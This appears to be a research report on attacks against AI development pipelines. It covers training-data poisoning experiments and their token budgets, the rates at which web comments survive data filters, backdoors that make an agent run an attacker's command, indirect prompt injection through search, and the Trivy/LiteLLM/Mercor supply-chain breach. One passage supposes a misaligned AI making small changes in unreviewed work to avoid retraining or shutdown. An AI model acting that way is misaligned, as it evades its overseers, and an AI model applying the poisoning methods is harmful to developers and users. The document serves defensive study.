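In a Liverpool burglary prevention project, burglary fell both in the protected homes and in unprotected homes close by. Burglars may not have known where the protection ended, or may have decided that finding another target was too much effort. In interviews that Bennett and Wright published in 1984, only 43% of burglars said they would look for another opportunity if something stopped them.

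Something similar could happen with AI. A backdoor planted upstream still has to act through the released product, where better monitoring might catch it. Suppose that in the invented example, guarding the product more closely also halves the chance that web poisoning succeeds, from 2% to 1%. The gain from poisoning then falls to 0, and the attacker has no better target to switch to. This protection would be weaker against a backdoor with a rare trigger.

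The crime studies are a limited guide to how attackers on AI development would behave. Most tested whether crime moved to nearby places. Only 14% of the observations that Guerette and Bowers examined tested for a switch to a different kind of target, which is closer to what an attacker does in moving from a chatbot to its training data. Follow-up periods were often short, while poisoned text might take many months to reach a released model. A shift towards poisoning would also be harder to count than a shift in burglaries, because burglary victims usually notice the crime.

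The offenders differ too. Many burglars take opportunities close to home and stop when those run out, whereas a state can pay a team to target the same lab for years. The studies give good reason to doubt that displacement is automatic, but they provide little evidence about how such a team would behave.

### What each kind of attacker wants

The example's values and chances depend on the attacker's aim, so different attackers should prefer different stages. The table gives the likely preferences of four kinds of attacker. A misaligned AI is one with goals its developers did not intend.

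| Attacker | Aim | How long the attack must stay hidden | Likely first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionists | Quick money | Until they have copied or locked the files | Data vendors, or the systems that serve the model |
| States | Lasting access | Years | Software suppliers and post-training data |
| Activists | Visible damage | Until the damage reaches the public | The released product, or web text if they have little money or skill |
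| A misaligned AI | Influence over its successors | At least until a successor has finished training | Data and code that it already works on |

Extortionists have little use for poisoning, because it can't make them money until the lab releases the model. Even then, the access it gives them is hard to turn into money. Herley points out that even stolen bank passwords are hard to cash in. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves need to recruit people who will pass the money on in a way that can't be reversed.

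Banerjee and Aarne also consider a scheme in which someone buys certain shares and then poisons a model to favour them. They doubt it would be worth the trouble, because the attacker couldn't predict how the model would affect real trades and regulators might notice the unusual buying. If an extortionist valued successful poisoning at 10 in the invented example, the expected gain would be −0.8, and stronger guarding elsewhere would not make it attractive. Extortionists might still attack a poorly guarded data vendor, but to steal or lock its files rather than to poison a model.

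States can wait longer and care more about reliability. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that post-training data gets less vetting than web text, because labs expect outsiders to poison the web but may underestimate the threat from their own insiders. Someone with inside access can also study the filters and write examples that pass them. But the state must recruit an employee or break in, and discovery could bring sanctions or retaliation. It may also want to save its limited supply of secret software flaws for other targets.

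Software suppliers also offer a state longer-lasting access, because a compromise of a widely used library could last through several generations of models, while a backdoor in one model's training data disappears with that model unless the lab reuses the data. A state can also try several routes at once. It might poison the web because this is cheap and hard to trace, while also trying to recruit someone at a vendor. Guarding one route better would then change how the state divides its effort, but might not move the whole attack.

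For activists, publicity is part of the goal. Poisoning that makes a model obviously worse would probably show up in the lab's own performance tests, so it might delay a release without embarrassing the lab publicly. Making the released product fail in front of its users is quicker and more visible. Activists with few resources could still post poisoned text on the web in the hope that a lab trains on it. Banerjee and Aarne expect terrorist groups to try crude poisoning of public datasets for a similar reason. They rate an attempt as moderately likely, but less likely to succeed than one by a state.

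A misaligned AI that already writes a lab's training code or data wouldn't need to break in. Its main risk would be discovery, after which the lab could retrain it or shut it down, so it would have reason to prefer small changes in work that nobody reads closely. Banerjee and Aarne describe one possible method, in which a model passes on a trait to another model through examples that seem unrelated to it. This works only if both models come from the same pretrained base, so a successor that the lab pretrained from scratch wouldn't pick up the trait. But like a human insider, a misaligned AI might be able to learn which parts of its work people review and choose a stage because nobody was watching it, which most outsiders can't do.

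## Can outsiders corrupt a model by planting text on the web?

Experiments show that a small amount of planted text in the training data can change a model's behaviour. It is less certain how much planted text gets into that data and how much of its effect survives later training. Reports of poisoned chatbots are common, but in most cases where the cause is reasonably clear, the chatbot found the text through a live web search rather than learning it in training.

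### From a web page to a training set

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, 2023) described two ways for an outsider to get text into well-known datasets. The first worked on datasets that were only lists of web addresses, which left each developer to download the pages. An attacker could buy a listed domain name after it expired and give later downloaders different content. The second used Wikipedia, which releases full copies of itself on a schedule. An attacker who makes a false edit just before the release gets it into the copy, even if volunteers remove it from the site minutes later. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 team's estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. That would have been about 0.27% of Dolma,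 an open training dataset.

Both methods depend on knowing which sources a developer will use. They work less well on general web text, which makes up most of a modern training set, because the attacker can't tell which pages a crawler will take or which will pass the filters. Common Crawl also stores its own copies of pages, so someone who buys a domain after a crawl can only affect later crawls. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used to train Olmo 3, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026).

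Graf and colleagues studied an attacker who posts comments on as many sites as possible, which requires no knowledge of the developer's plans. They scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release for comment sections. They replaced real comments with their own, only in the stored copies, and ran the pages through the Olmo team's published filters. Each percentage below is a share of what remained after the previous step.

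| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment is still there after software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% |
| The page passes the checks for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All five steps | 0.13% |

Overall, about one page in 750 can be poisoned this way, so an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the training set would need to try about 190,000. Most of those attempts fail immediately because the page has no comment section. If the attacker tries only pages that have one, about one comment in 25 gets into the training set, and 250 poisoned pages take around 6,300 comments.

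The real number could be well above that, because the simulation assumes that every site accepts the comment, and many sites require a login or block spam. It could also be lower if an attacker first tests comments against the Olmo filters, which anyone can download. Attackers can't do this with a commercial lab's private filters.

Comments also get around the removal of duplicates, which works well against copied pages. Each copy of a comment sits under a different article, and Graf and colleagues found that removing duplicate documents made no difference to how many comments survived. The filters judge whole pages, so a short comment under a good article benefits from the article's score.

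Other kinds of planted text succeed less often. Online advertisements let a stranger place text on thousands of sites, but Graf and colleagues found that the crawler's software never extracts the ads' text. Some developers now have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In the team's tests, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of the false claims.

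### How much poison it takes

Researchers used to describe the amount of poisoned text as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. If an attacker needed a fixed share, large models would be hard to poison. The Olmo 3 training mixture held roughly 6 trillion tokens, so an attacker who needed 0.1% of it would have to plant about 6 billion tokens, or several million long documents.

Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). Half the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest saw 260 billion tokens. The other half, all at the two smaller sizes, trained on either half or double that ratio. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained three models for each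 combination of settings.

The researchers planted a harmless behaviour: the model produces gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and then random tokens. Researchers can measure this behaviour even in a model that has only been through pretraining. They gave each model 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is. A rise of more than 50 meant that the writing had visibly broken down.

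The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack.

The number of planted documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. If attackers need a fixed number, their work stays the same as the training data grows, and a developer who collects from more sites gives them more places to post. If they needed a fixed share, doubling the training data would double their work. The number probably stays fixed because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the additional clean text.

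In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues took a half-trained copy of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Phrases that resembled the trigger did not activate the backdoor. When they poisoned fine-tuning data, the number of examples also mattered more than the share.

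The Pythia backdoor weakened when the team continued training on clean text alone. The rate depended on how they had spread the poison through the earlier training, but they could not explain the pattern from three comparisons. The effect of poison added early in pretraining might therefore fade before training ends.

### Whether a backdoor survives post-training

A pretrained model still goes through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and Souly and colleagues did not test how these stages affect the backdoor. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that a gibberish backdoor lasted through fine-tuning and preference training. But they poisoned 0.1% of the data, and their larger models were trained on less text than usual for their size.

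Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a much more dangerous behaviour through the whole process. They built an agent that carries out requests by typing commands into a computer. When it saw the trigger, the agent was meant to run a command that downloads a program from the attacker's website and starts it. The attacker could replace that program at any time, so the same memorised command could do different things at different times.

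The team trained three models from scratch, using Alibaba's Qwen3 design at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text. Poison made up 0.1% of the training data in the main experiments. Post-training contained no poison and consisted of about 150,000 fine-tuning examples, 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

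Hu and colleagues tried two triggers, an ordinary file path that included an AI company's name and a string of characters that hardly ever appears in normal text. The file path is more worrying because it would appear naturally on the company's own machines, while the attacker would have to put the rare string somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page.

The researchers tested each trigger on about 1,000 new prompts, running each prompt 32 times. Their main measure counts a prompt as a success for the attacker if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries. They argue that this suits an agent that many people use many times, since one success may be all the attacker needs. The single-try rate is closer to the risk in any one use.

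| Model size | File path, at least once in 32 tries | File path, single try | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

These figures are averages over three training runs, measured after all post-training. The runs differed a lot; at 1.7 billion parameters, the 32-try rate for the file path ranged from 24% to 84%.

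Post-training made the backdoor easier to see. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the file path, the 32-try rate was 30.2% after pretraining and 92.0% after fine-tuning, and it barely changed after that. The pretrained model had not yet learned the format in which users talk to the agent. Once fine-tuning taught it that format, the association from pretraining showed up more often in its output. A developer who tested only the pretrained model would have underestimated the problem.

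The trigger also worked with file paths that had not appeared in the planted text, at almost the same rate as with those that had. The kind of document mattered more, since ordinary-looking text that stated the association as a fact gave the 92.7% figure, while imitation chat transcripts that demonstrated it gave 3.2%. A filter that looks for stray chat transcripts in web data would therefore miss the more effective attack.

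Clean models never produced the command, and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of tries when the trigger was missing. Poisoned models also did as well as clean models on tests of general ability, averaging 58.5% at the largest size, compared with 58.3% for clean models.

The 0.1% in these experiments is about 100 million tokens, which is a lot of text to get past a filter. The team also tried smaller amounts, with a single run for each. For the 4-billion model and the rare string, the 32-try rate was 20.0% in a run with 0.1% poison, 0.8% with a tenth as much, and 1.4% with the smallest amount, which was 2,500 documents. The single-try rates were 3.96%, 0.04% and 0.07%. Less poison should not work better, and Hu and colleagues attribute the increase at the smallest amount to chance.

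A rate of 1.4% means about 14 prompts out of 1,000, compared with none when the team removed the trigger. That is probably a real effect, but it is close to the noise seen elsewhere, since some models with 0.1% poison produced the command on up to 1.0% of prompts without the trigger.

With 250 documents, which was enough for gibberish, all five runs ended at 0%. The file path was also at 0% with 2,500 documents in both of the smaller models. The study's most alarming result came from the file path on the 4-billion-parameter model at the full 0.1%, but the team didn't test any amount between 250 documents and that level. The attack might need nearly 100 million tokens, or it might work with far fewer.

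The claim that larger models are more vulnerable also looks weaker at lower rates. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the 32-try rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. These runs used different amounts of clean text and each was done only once, so they don't overturn the main result, but they make it risky to extend the trend to commercial models.

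Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with a different kind of poison. They planted comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The comments contained no trigger, because the aim was to shift the model's preference in general. To measure the shift, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to pairs of sentences that differed only in which company they favoured.

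In these experiments, fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the poison's effect, and removed more in larger models. With 0.001% of its training data poisoned, the largest pretrained model preferred the planted company 63.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning shrank that gap from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3. With 0.1% poisoned, the gap shrank from 19.0 points to 2.6. In the smallest model, it shrank from 18.6 points to 7.4.

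Both results could be right. A general preference shows up in everyday questions and answers, which fine-tuning reshapes, whereas clean training data doesn't contain the secret trigger and so doesn't train the model to stop responding to it. Neither team tested this explanation, and it is incomplete, since the fine-tuning data probably contained little about Boeing either. The safest reading is that persistence depends on the behaviour the attacker wants, so results for backdoors shouldn't be used to predict the effects of propaganda, or vice versa.

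### Comparing the budgets

Souly and colleagues used documents averaging 1,680 tokens, while Hu and colleagues used documents averaging about 200. Comparing the experiments by number of documents is therefore misleading, so the table converts the document counts to tokens.

| Experiment | Poisoned tokens | Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 250 documents | About 50,000 | Runs a command, after post-training | 0% in 32 tries |
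| Souly and colleagues, 100 documents | About 170,000 | Gibberish, after pretraining only | Failed |
| Souly and colleagues, 250 documents | 420,000 | Gibberish, after pretraining only | Worked at every size |
| Hu and colleagues, 2,500 documents | About 500,000 | Runs a command, after post-training | 0% to 1.4% in 32 tries |
| Graf and colleagues, largest model, 0.001% poison | About 520,000 | Prefers one company | Up 11.2 points after pretraining, 2.3 after fine-tuning |
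| Hu and colleagues, 4-billion model, 0.1% poison | About 100 million | Runs a command, after post-training | 10.5% (rare string) or 92.7% (file path) in 32 tries |

The 250-document runs that ended at 0% don't contradict the gibberish result, because they contained only about an eighth as much poisoned text. The fairer comparison is at around half a million poisoned tokens, which reliably produced gibberish in pretrained models of up to 13 billion parameters. With that amount, fine-tuned models slightly preferred a company and occasionally produced a command. A precise command is harder to produce than nonsense, and the fine-tuned models had also been through post-training, so the comparison can't show which of these two factors made the difference.

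Length also affects the estimate for web comments. Graf and colleagues took their target of 250 poisoned pages from the gibberish experiments, but their own comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. At that length, 250 comments contain about 3% as much text as the 250 documents that worked. Matching those documents' 420,000 tokens would take about 8,400 surviving comments, which would mean posting more than 200,000. Someone with automated posting software could attempt that. None of these experiments tested whether many short comments work as well as fewer long documents.

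### What the experiments leave out

The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the largest to go through post-training had 4 billion. Leading commercial models are far bigger. Hu and colleagues expect those models to be at least as vulnerable, but acknowledge that they couldn't afford to test them.

Both backdoor studies added the poison directly to the training data after filtering. The comment study tested the filters but used much smaller models and had no trigger. No experiment here follows poison from a live web page to a finished assistant, partly because that would pollute the web for everyone who trains on it. Multiplying the rate at which poison survives filtering in one study by the success rate in another gives only a rough idea of the danger, since text that works well as poison may not be the text most likely to pass the filters.

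Commercial training also has steps that could strengthen or weaken the attack. Developers may repeat a poisoned page several times if the quality classifier scores it highly, while midtraining on more carefully chosen data might reduce the poison's effect. Hu and colleagues did no midtraining and only a small amount of post-training. Longer post-training might remove more of the poison's effect.

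The planted behaviours were also simple. Gibberish, a change of language and a fixed command are responses a model can memorise. An attacker might prefer a coding agent that adds a different subtle flaw to each program it writes, and Hu and colleagues say nobody knows whether such a flexible behaviour would last as well as the simple ones.

Attackers also face a trade-off in choosing a trigger. Banerjee points out that a backdoor that works in many situations is likely to show up in testing before release, while one that needs an obscure phrase stays hidden but affects few people. An attacker could partly avoid this trade-off by putting the phrase into systems they have already broken into. The file path falls between the two, since it is common at one company and rare elsewhere.

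### Has it happened to a released model?

A chatbot can repeat planted text that it never trained on. Many chatbots search the web before answering, and the pages they find go into the prompt along with the user's question. Security researchers call it indirect prompt injection when one of those pages contains instructions that the model follows. The model's weights don't change, and the effect ends when someone removes the page or turns off the search. Poisoned training data affects only models trained after the text appeared, but it keeps affecting them after the page is gone.

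News reports often confuse corrupting a model's training data with planting text that a chatbot finds by searching the web. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who put up a made-up web page about the best hot-dog eaters among technology reporters. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. Companies don't train and release new models that quickly, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching.

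The same distinction applies to the better-known cases.

| Case | Was the text planted deliberately? | How it reached the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | Yes | Search, in the cases where chatbots cited it |
| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Yes, by the planter's own account | Training, by the same account |
| Qwen 2.5-Max, 2025 | Yes | Search |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Apparently not | Unclear |
| DuckDuckGo's AI answers, 2026 | Yes | Search |
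| Poison Fountain, 2026 | Yes | No known effect on a model |

#### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a Russian group of about 150 websites that have published millions of articles. Banerjee describes the articles as designed for AI companies' crawlers, so the network was deliberately trying to influence AI. But he found no good evidence that the articles had got into training data and changed how a model behaves.

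The alarm began with a report by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. NewsGuard did not publish the questions it had asked the chatbots, so nobody could repeat the test. Banerjee cites a later preliminary study in which 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation. Few answers mentioned Pravda sites, and almost all of those were responses to narrow questions on topics with little reliable coverage. The researchers blamed these "data voids", where a search returns a Pravda article because there is hardly anything else to find.

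A chatbot that repeats a Russian government claim without citing a source would not prove much either, because the same claims appear on many other sites, including ones that rebut them. To trace an answer to Pravda articles in the training data, researchers would need a claim that appeared nowhere else, or access to the data itself.

#### Pliny the Liberator

A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator publishes "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) on GitHub and X. Accounts differ on which AI models Pliny's text affected and whether Pliny intended the effect.

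In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne present it as proven that Pliny backdoored DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, by placing text in public code repositories on which DeepSeek trained. In an earlier post, Banerjee gave a different example, Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI. He called that case accidental and said he knew of no evidence that Pliny had been secretly poisoning public repositories.

In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) attribute the R1 jailbreak to text in the model's training data, not to live internet access, and suggest that Pliny had planned it. So the R1 case was probably deliberate, and Banerjee's earlier remark about repositories was wrong or at least out of date.

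It is harder to establish that R1 learned the text in training, because DeepSeek has not published the training data. A successful jailbreak is also weak evidence of poisoning, since a clever prompt can work on a model that has never seen it. A convincing test would compare R1 with a similar model trained without Pliny's text, or at least show that R1 responds to some phrase that means nothing to other models. R1's weights are public, so anyone can run it offline to rule out the possibility that it found the text through web search. That makes the claim more credible than one about a closed model, but it still comes from a co-author and the person who says they planted the text.

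Around the same time, Pliny jailbroke Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max into reciting obscene song lyrics. The Stack quotes Pliny as saying that the attack used the model's search tool to find instructions "seeded into the internet months ago". Some observers called this poisoned training data. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, classed it as indirect prompt injection, which Pliny's description supports. Simonovich added that the same text could poison a model that later trained on it.

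The Grok 4 case is the least certain. Banerjee says that xAI trained the model on X posts full of Pliny's jailbreaks, and that typing a short tag with Pliny's name was then enough to remove its safeguards. He attributes this to training, but search could have had the same effect. Willison (2025), in *Grok 3 is highly vulnerable to indirect prompt injection*, noted that Grok 3 apparently searched X as part of every response. One user showed that a post containing an invented word and an instruction could make Grok 3 follow the instruction whenever someone used the word. To an ordinary user, this looks just like a backdoor, because a strange word triggers a fixed response.

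When Grok 4 came out, Willison (2025) observed that it also searched X before answering some questions. Running the tag with search turned off would show whether search or training was the cause. Without a published test of that kind, Grok 4 is only a possible example of accidental poisoning. If training was the cause, it would mean that someone can create a backdoor without meaning to, just by posting the same odd phrase very often for other people to read.

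#### The activist campaign

In 2026 some opponents of AI began openly trying to poison training data. Futurism reported in January on Poison Fountain, a project that tries to get AI companies' crawlers to collect text that would damage the companies' models. A source told The Register that the project's members work for major American AI companies. If so, they may know more than most outsiders about how those companies filter their data.

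A larger group formed on Reddit in January and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). The group hopes to make future models less useful by feeding them enough bad information, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*.

The Reddit group's best-known success was in a search engine's AI answers, not in a model's training. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) reported in June that DuckDuckGo's AI answers said President Trump had died of rabies after catching it from Vice President Vance. Vance's death from rabies was a running joke in the group. DuckDuckGo uses models from other companies, and at least one of those Dellinger lists, Claude 4.5 Haiku, came out in October 2025, before the group existed. The false story appeared in answers that summarise search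 results, so the model most likely drew on the group's posts and treated them as fact. Dellinger also attributes the error to the model connecting separate sources wrongly.

Models trained later in 2026 could have taken in the same posts. The experiments suggest most of this material would have little effect. In the backdoor experiments, the poison linked one trigger to one response, and nothing else in the training data contradicted it. Random errors lack that consistency, and a false story about a famous person's death has to compete with thousands of accurate articles. A made-up phrase or an obscure subject would be an easier target because little else is written about it, which is also why data voids make search vulnerable.

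#### Why search has been the easier route

In the clearest cases, the planted text reached the model while people were using it. These attacks happen after training, although the headlines mention training data. An attacker needs only one page that the search tool finds, and the attack can work within a day. Kevin Breen of the security company Immersive Labs told The Stack that poisoning the outside sources a model consults would be much easier than poisoning a leading company's training set.

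Planting text in training data is therefore a poor way to make a chatbot repeat a false story, even if nobody is watching the data. It is more useful to an attacker who needs the effect to last after the page is gone, or to work in a model that cannot search the web.

Such an attacker would also leave much less for outsiders to find. People discovered the rabies story because it appeared in their search results, but a backdoor with a rare trigger might affect nobody until the attacker used it. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore good evidence against widespread, obvious damage from training on web text, but not against hidden backdoors.

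Banerjee suggests looking for backdoors by running the entire training set back through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour. If the poisoned text contained the trigger phrase, this could reveal both the phrase and the backdoor it activates. But it would take a lot of computing power, and would work only if the company had kept an unaltered copy of the data and had some idea what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

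## How have attackers reached AI developers through suppliers and software?

Break-ins at the companies and software projects that AI developers depend on are much better documented than poisoned web text. In spring 2026, attackers moved from a free security tool to a programming library, and from there into Mercor, a data vendor whose customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They stole passwords and files. No public evidence shows that they altered training data or a model.

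### From a security scanner to a data vendor

The chain began with Trivy, Aqua Security's free tool for scanning software for known weaknesses. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) dates the first break-in to late February. Attackers exploited a configuration mistake in the automated system that builds and releases Trivy. They stole an access token, which works like a password and had broad permissions over that system.

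On 1 March the Trivy team disclosed the break-in and replaced its passwords and tokens, but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used the ones that still worked to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also tampered with a companion tool that runs Trivy inside other projects' build systems, moving 76 of its 77 version labels to their own code. Projects that requested a version they had trusted for years received the malicious one. The new code searched for passwords and keys, sent them to the attackers and then ran the real scan, so users saw the results they expected.

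The team found and contained this attack in about three hours, though people could still get the altered companion tool until the next morning. On 22 March the attackers got back in and published more malicious copies.

LiteLLM, a library that lets a program send requests to many different AI models, ran Trivy in its build system to check for security problems. In *Security Townhall Updates*, the company's two leaders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), identify three weaknesses that they believe let the attackers in. The build system didn't require a version of Trivy that the team had already checked. Every build step shared one environment. That environment also held the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM, so the malicious Trivy could read them.

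A tool that LiteLLM had added for safety left it exposed. A scanner needs to read a project's files, but it can do that without the password for publishing the project. Extra checking can make a stage less safe if the checking tool has more access than it needs.

The first malicious version of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the main public index of Python software, at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and a second followed soon after, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) also gives 24 March, and lists 27 March for Telnyx, another package that the attackers hit. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) incorrectly gives 27 March for LiteLLM and attributes the same date to a lawsuit against Mercor. The later reports probably confused the two packages.

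The malicious versions collected passwords, cloud keys and database credentials. The attackers uploaded these versions directly to PyPI and left LiteLLM's public source code unchanged, so reading that code would not have revealed the attack. Being able to inspect open-source code offers only limited protection, because most users install the packaged version and few people compare it with the source.

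LiteLLM says the two malicious versions of its package were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts it at two hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure fits the download numbers better. LiteLLM normally gets around 1,700 downloads a minute across all versions, or about 68,000 in 40 minutes, so the malicious versions alone would have needed almost twice the normal traffic to reach 119,000 in that time. Over two and a half hours, 119,000 is a little under half the normal traffic, which matches PyPI's estimate that 40–50% of installations automatically take the newest version.

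The number of victims is probably much lower than the number of downloads, because automated build systems may download the same package many times a day.

Users found the problem, and the first report reached PyPI one hour and 19 minutes after the upload. Twelve more followed. FutureSearch says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that it sent the first report. PyPI took another hour and 12 minutes to quarantine the packages. Three days later, PyPI's system automatically quarantined the Telnyx packages after reports from trusted users, but they had been available for three hours and 42 minutes.

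### Who was behind it

A comment in the Trivy malware attributed it to TeamPCP, a group known for data theft, ransomware and mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Aqua Security notes that someone could have planted the name to mislead investigators, but finds the attribution plausible because the code searches for cryptocurrency wallets and resembles the group's earlier tools.

TeamPCP doesn't seem to have set out to attack Mercor specifically. The malicious version of LiteLLM went to anyone who installed it, and The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* reports Mercor's statement that thousands of firms were affected. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) adds that TeamPCP reportedly said it planned to work with extortion groups to target the affected companies.

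If that is how it worked, the attackers broke in first and chose their victims afterwards. That would weaken Florêncio and Herley's point that criminals can't tell in advance which weak targets are worth the effort. A thief who already holds a company's passwords can look through its files to decide whether it is worth attacking further, so a small data vendor that installs the same software as everyone else can't rely on being obscure.

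The case only partly supports the idea that attackers seek out the least-watched stage. The attackers needed popular tools like Trivy and LiteLLM to reach thousands of companies, but the process for releasing those tools was weakly guarded. Many people could read the code, while few outsiders could see which credentials the build systems held or whether a team had replaced all of them after a theft.

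### What Mercor lost

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to write and judge training examples. It told affected workers in a letter dated 25 June, *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. In the letter, Mercor calls LiteLLM a code scanning tool, but that description fits Trivy. Mercor (2026) published a more general account on the same day.

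The extortion group Lapsus$ had already claimed responsibility for the theft and was offering the data for sale. Mercor has confirmed much less than the group claims.

| Subject | What Mercor has confirmed | What others have claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Total amount | An intruder downloaded data; Mercor gives no total | Lapsus$: as much as four terabytes |
| Mercor's own software | Not mentioned | 939 gigabytes of source code |
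| Workers | Sensitive information about a "very limited subset" of nearly five million people | A 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents; a lawsuit says more than 40,000 people were exposed |
| Employees | No data affected | No specific claim |
| Customers | A "very limited" impact | Unconfirmed reports that the thieves took customers' datasets and details of secret projects |

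The detailed figures for the amount of data stolen come from the hacking groups and court filings. The Next Web reports the four terabytes as Mercor's own finding, but TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) says Mercor had not confirmed the figure, and the company's June account doesn't mention it. Lapsus$ was trying to sell the data, so it had a reason to exaggerate. The theft itself isn't in doubt, because Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include internal messages, ticketing records and videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems.

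The two accounts of the harm to workers differ less than they seem to, because forty thousand people would be less than 1% of Mercor's five million, and the company could call that a very limited subset.

The claims about customers matter more for AI development, but they are also the weakest. A vendor's instructions can reveal what a lab is trying to teach its next model and how the lab judges answers. But the four terabytes, as described, are mostly interviews and identity documents, with no separate category for customers' training data. Even if Lapsus$ is right about the total, that wouldn't show it has any lab's training methods, though the source code and internal messages could describe some of them.

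Mercor hasn't said publicly whether the intruder altered anything. The malware was built to steal database passwords and cloud keys, which often let the holder change files as well as read them, and the intruder had up to a week to act. Mercor says many of its customers run their projects on their own platforms, which would have made that work harder to reach. No one has publicly reported that training data was altered, but the public account covers only what the intruder downloaded.

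Mercor says it discovered the activity quickly, but it doesn't say whether its staff noticed the intruder themselves or went looking after LiteLLM's warning. LiteLLM published that warning on 24 March, so the intruder may have kept access for almost six days afterward.

### How the labs responded

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely in early April, according to a WIRED report that TechRepublic summarises. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its private training data. Anthropic had made no public comment by 4 April, although The Next Web reported that it was investigating too.

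Meta later ended its relationship with Mercor. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta did so as part of a security review. But Mercor said in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it over the previous few months. Both statements can be true only if Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab or counts only the customers that stayed.

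The breach doesn't seem to have damaged Mercor's business much otherwise. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that the company was in early talks to raise money at a $20 billion valuation, double that of the previous October. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still customers.

The risk of losing a customer as large as Meta gives other vendors a reason to improve their security. But if a vendor can suffer a week-long intrusion and then double in value, that may not be reason enough. Anderson and Moore's point about banks applies here, since Mercor's workers and customers bear much of the harm from stolen data.

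The labs' reported concerns were also mostly about theft. OpenAI asked whether anyone had seen its data, and press coverage was about competitors learning trade secrets. Labs may have checked privately whether recent deliveries from Mercor had changed, but none has said so. That fits Banerjee and Aarne's complaint that developers pay more attention to confidentiality than to integrity.

### The instructions at Scale AI

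A year earlier, another large data vendor, Scale AI, had exposed its customers' projects without any break-in. In June 2025, Business Insider found that the company was running projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) summarises what Business Insider's reporters saw in 85 documents totalling thousands of pages.

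The documents included at least seven confidential manuals for Google that described weaknesses in its chatbot Bard and how workers should address them. Meta's files included labelled audio clips for training a chatbot to speak. The documents also described at least ten projects for xAI, one of which used 700 prompts to improve the model's conversation. Other spreadsheets listed workers' private email addresses next to labels such as "high quality" and "cheating".

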